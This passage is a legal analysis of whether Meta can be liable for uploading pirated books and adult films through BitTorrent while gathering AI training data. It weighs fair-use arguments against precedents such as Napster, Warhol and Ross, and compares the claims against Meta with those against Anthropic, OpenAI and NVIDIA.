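By October, Meta had found several employees who appeared to have viewed or opened the companies' films, but it said it had no evidence that they had torrented them or that Meta had authorised any downloads. Van der Sar's *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* reports that Meta attributes most of the downloads to addresses it does not control. Meta says most of its addresses on the list belonged to a public internet service that it phased out in 2019. That service would not explain the downloads in December 2022 and May 2023 that Lee linked to Meta's addresses.

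### Claims against other developers

Anthropic's settlement ended most potential claims over its torrenting, though owners who opted out can still sue. OpenAI has admitted using books from shadow libraries but has resisted telling the publishers suing Meta how it got them. The claim against NVIDIA is that it helped customers obtain pirated books, which does not depend on whether NVIDIA uploaded any itself. The claims against Meta are therefore the most developed test of whether a developer can be liable for uploading.

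### Whether a fair download can excuse an upload

Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. Meta can argue that its uploads served the same purpose if its torrent client could not download without uploading, because a court could then treat the two as a single act. *Connectix* supports this argument up to a point, because it does not require a fair user to choose the method that makes the fewest copies. Meta can also argue that its uploads did little harm, since the people who received the pieces were already downloading the same books and could probably have got those pieces from someone else.

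The authors can answer that an upload has its own purpose. Meta wanted *The Herd* for training, but a stranger who received piece 7 was presumably assembling a free copy to read. Under *Warhol*, courts must examine the particular use, and this one resembles ordinary piracy. The Second Circuit allowed Google to give scans to libraries, but only after considering how the libraries would use them and noting that they had agreed to restrictions. Meta knew nothing about the people who received its pieces and could not restrict what they did.

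*Napster* is the closest precedent, and it favours the authors. The Ninth Circuit refused to excuse even a user who listed songs from her own CD so that she could reach them from another computer, because strangers could copy them too. Meta can distinguish the case by arguing that training, unlike listening to a song, is transformative. That argument may justify Meta's own copy, but it less clearly justifies the copies that other people receive. Judge Chhabria wrote in 2025 that helping others get books without paying would count against fair use.

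The tit-for-tat system makes it even harder to dismiss the uploads as a side effect. If uploading sped up Meta's downloads, the company in effect traded pieces of some authors' books for faster access to others. Meta's argument about harm also has a weakness, because courts assess market harm as if everyone behaved like the defendant. Every user in the example could say that the other eight would have supplied the missing pieces, yet together they distributed the novel.

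Meta's defence is strongest for books it could get only by torrent, using a client that could not block uploads. It is weaker for LibGen files that Meta could have downloaded directly, and weaker still for seeding, since nobody needs to seed a file to obtain it. The film companies allege that Meta kept uploading 1,335 films for at least three days after it had complete copies. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit held that convenience does not justify copying. Chhabria does not have to follow that court, but the authors can use the same argument against Meta's claim that BitTorrent was more efficient.

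A ruling against Meta on this point might change little about how developers train models, because they could use a torrent client that blocks uploads, download files directly or buy the books. The ruling could still be expensive for Meta, since an author could recover statutory damages for an unlawful upload even if training on the same book was fair use.
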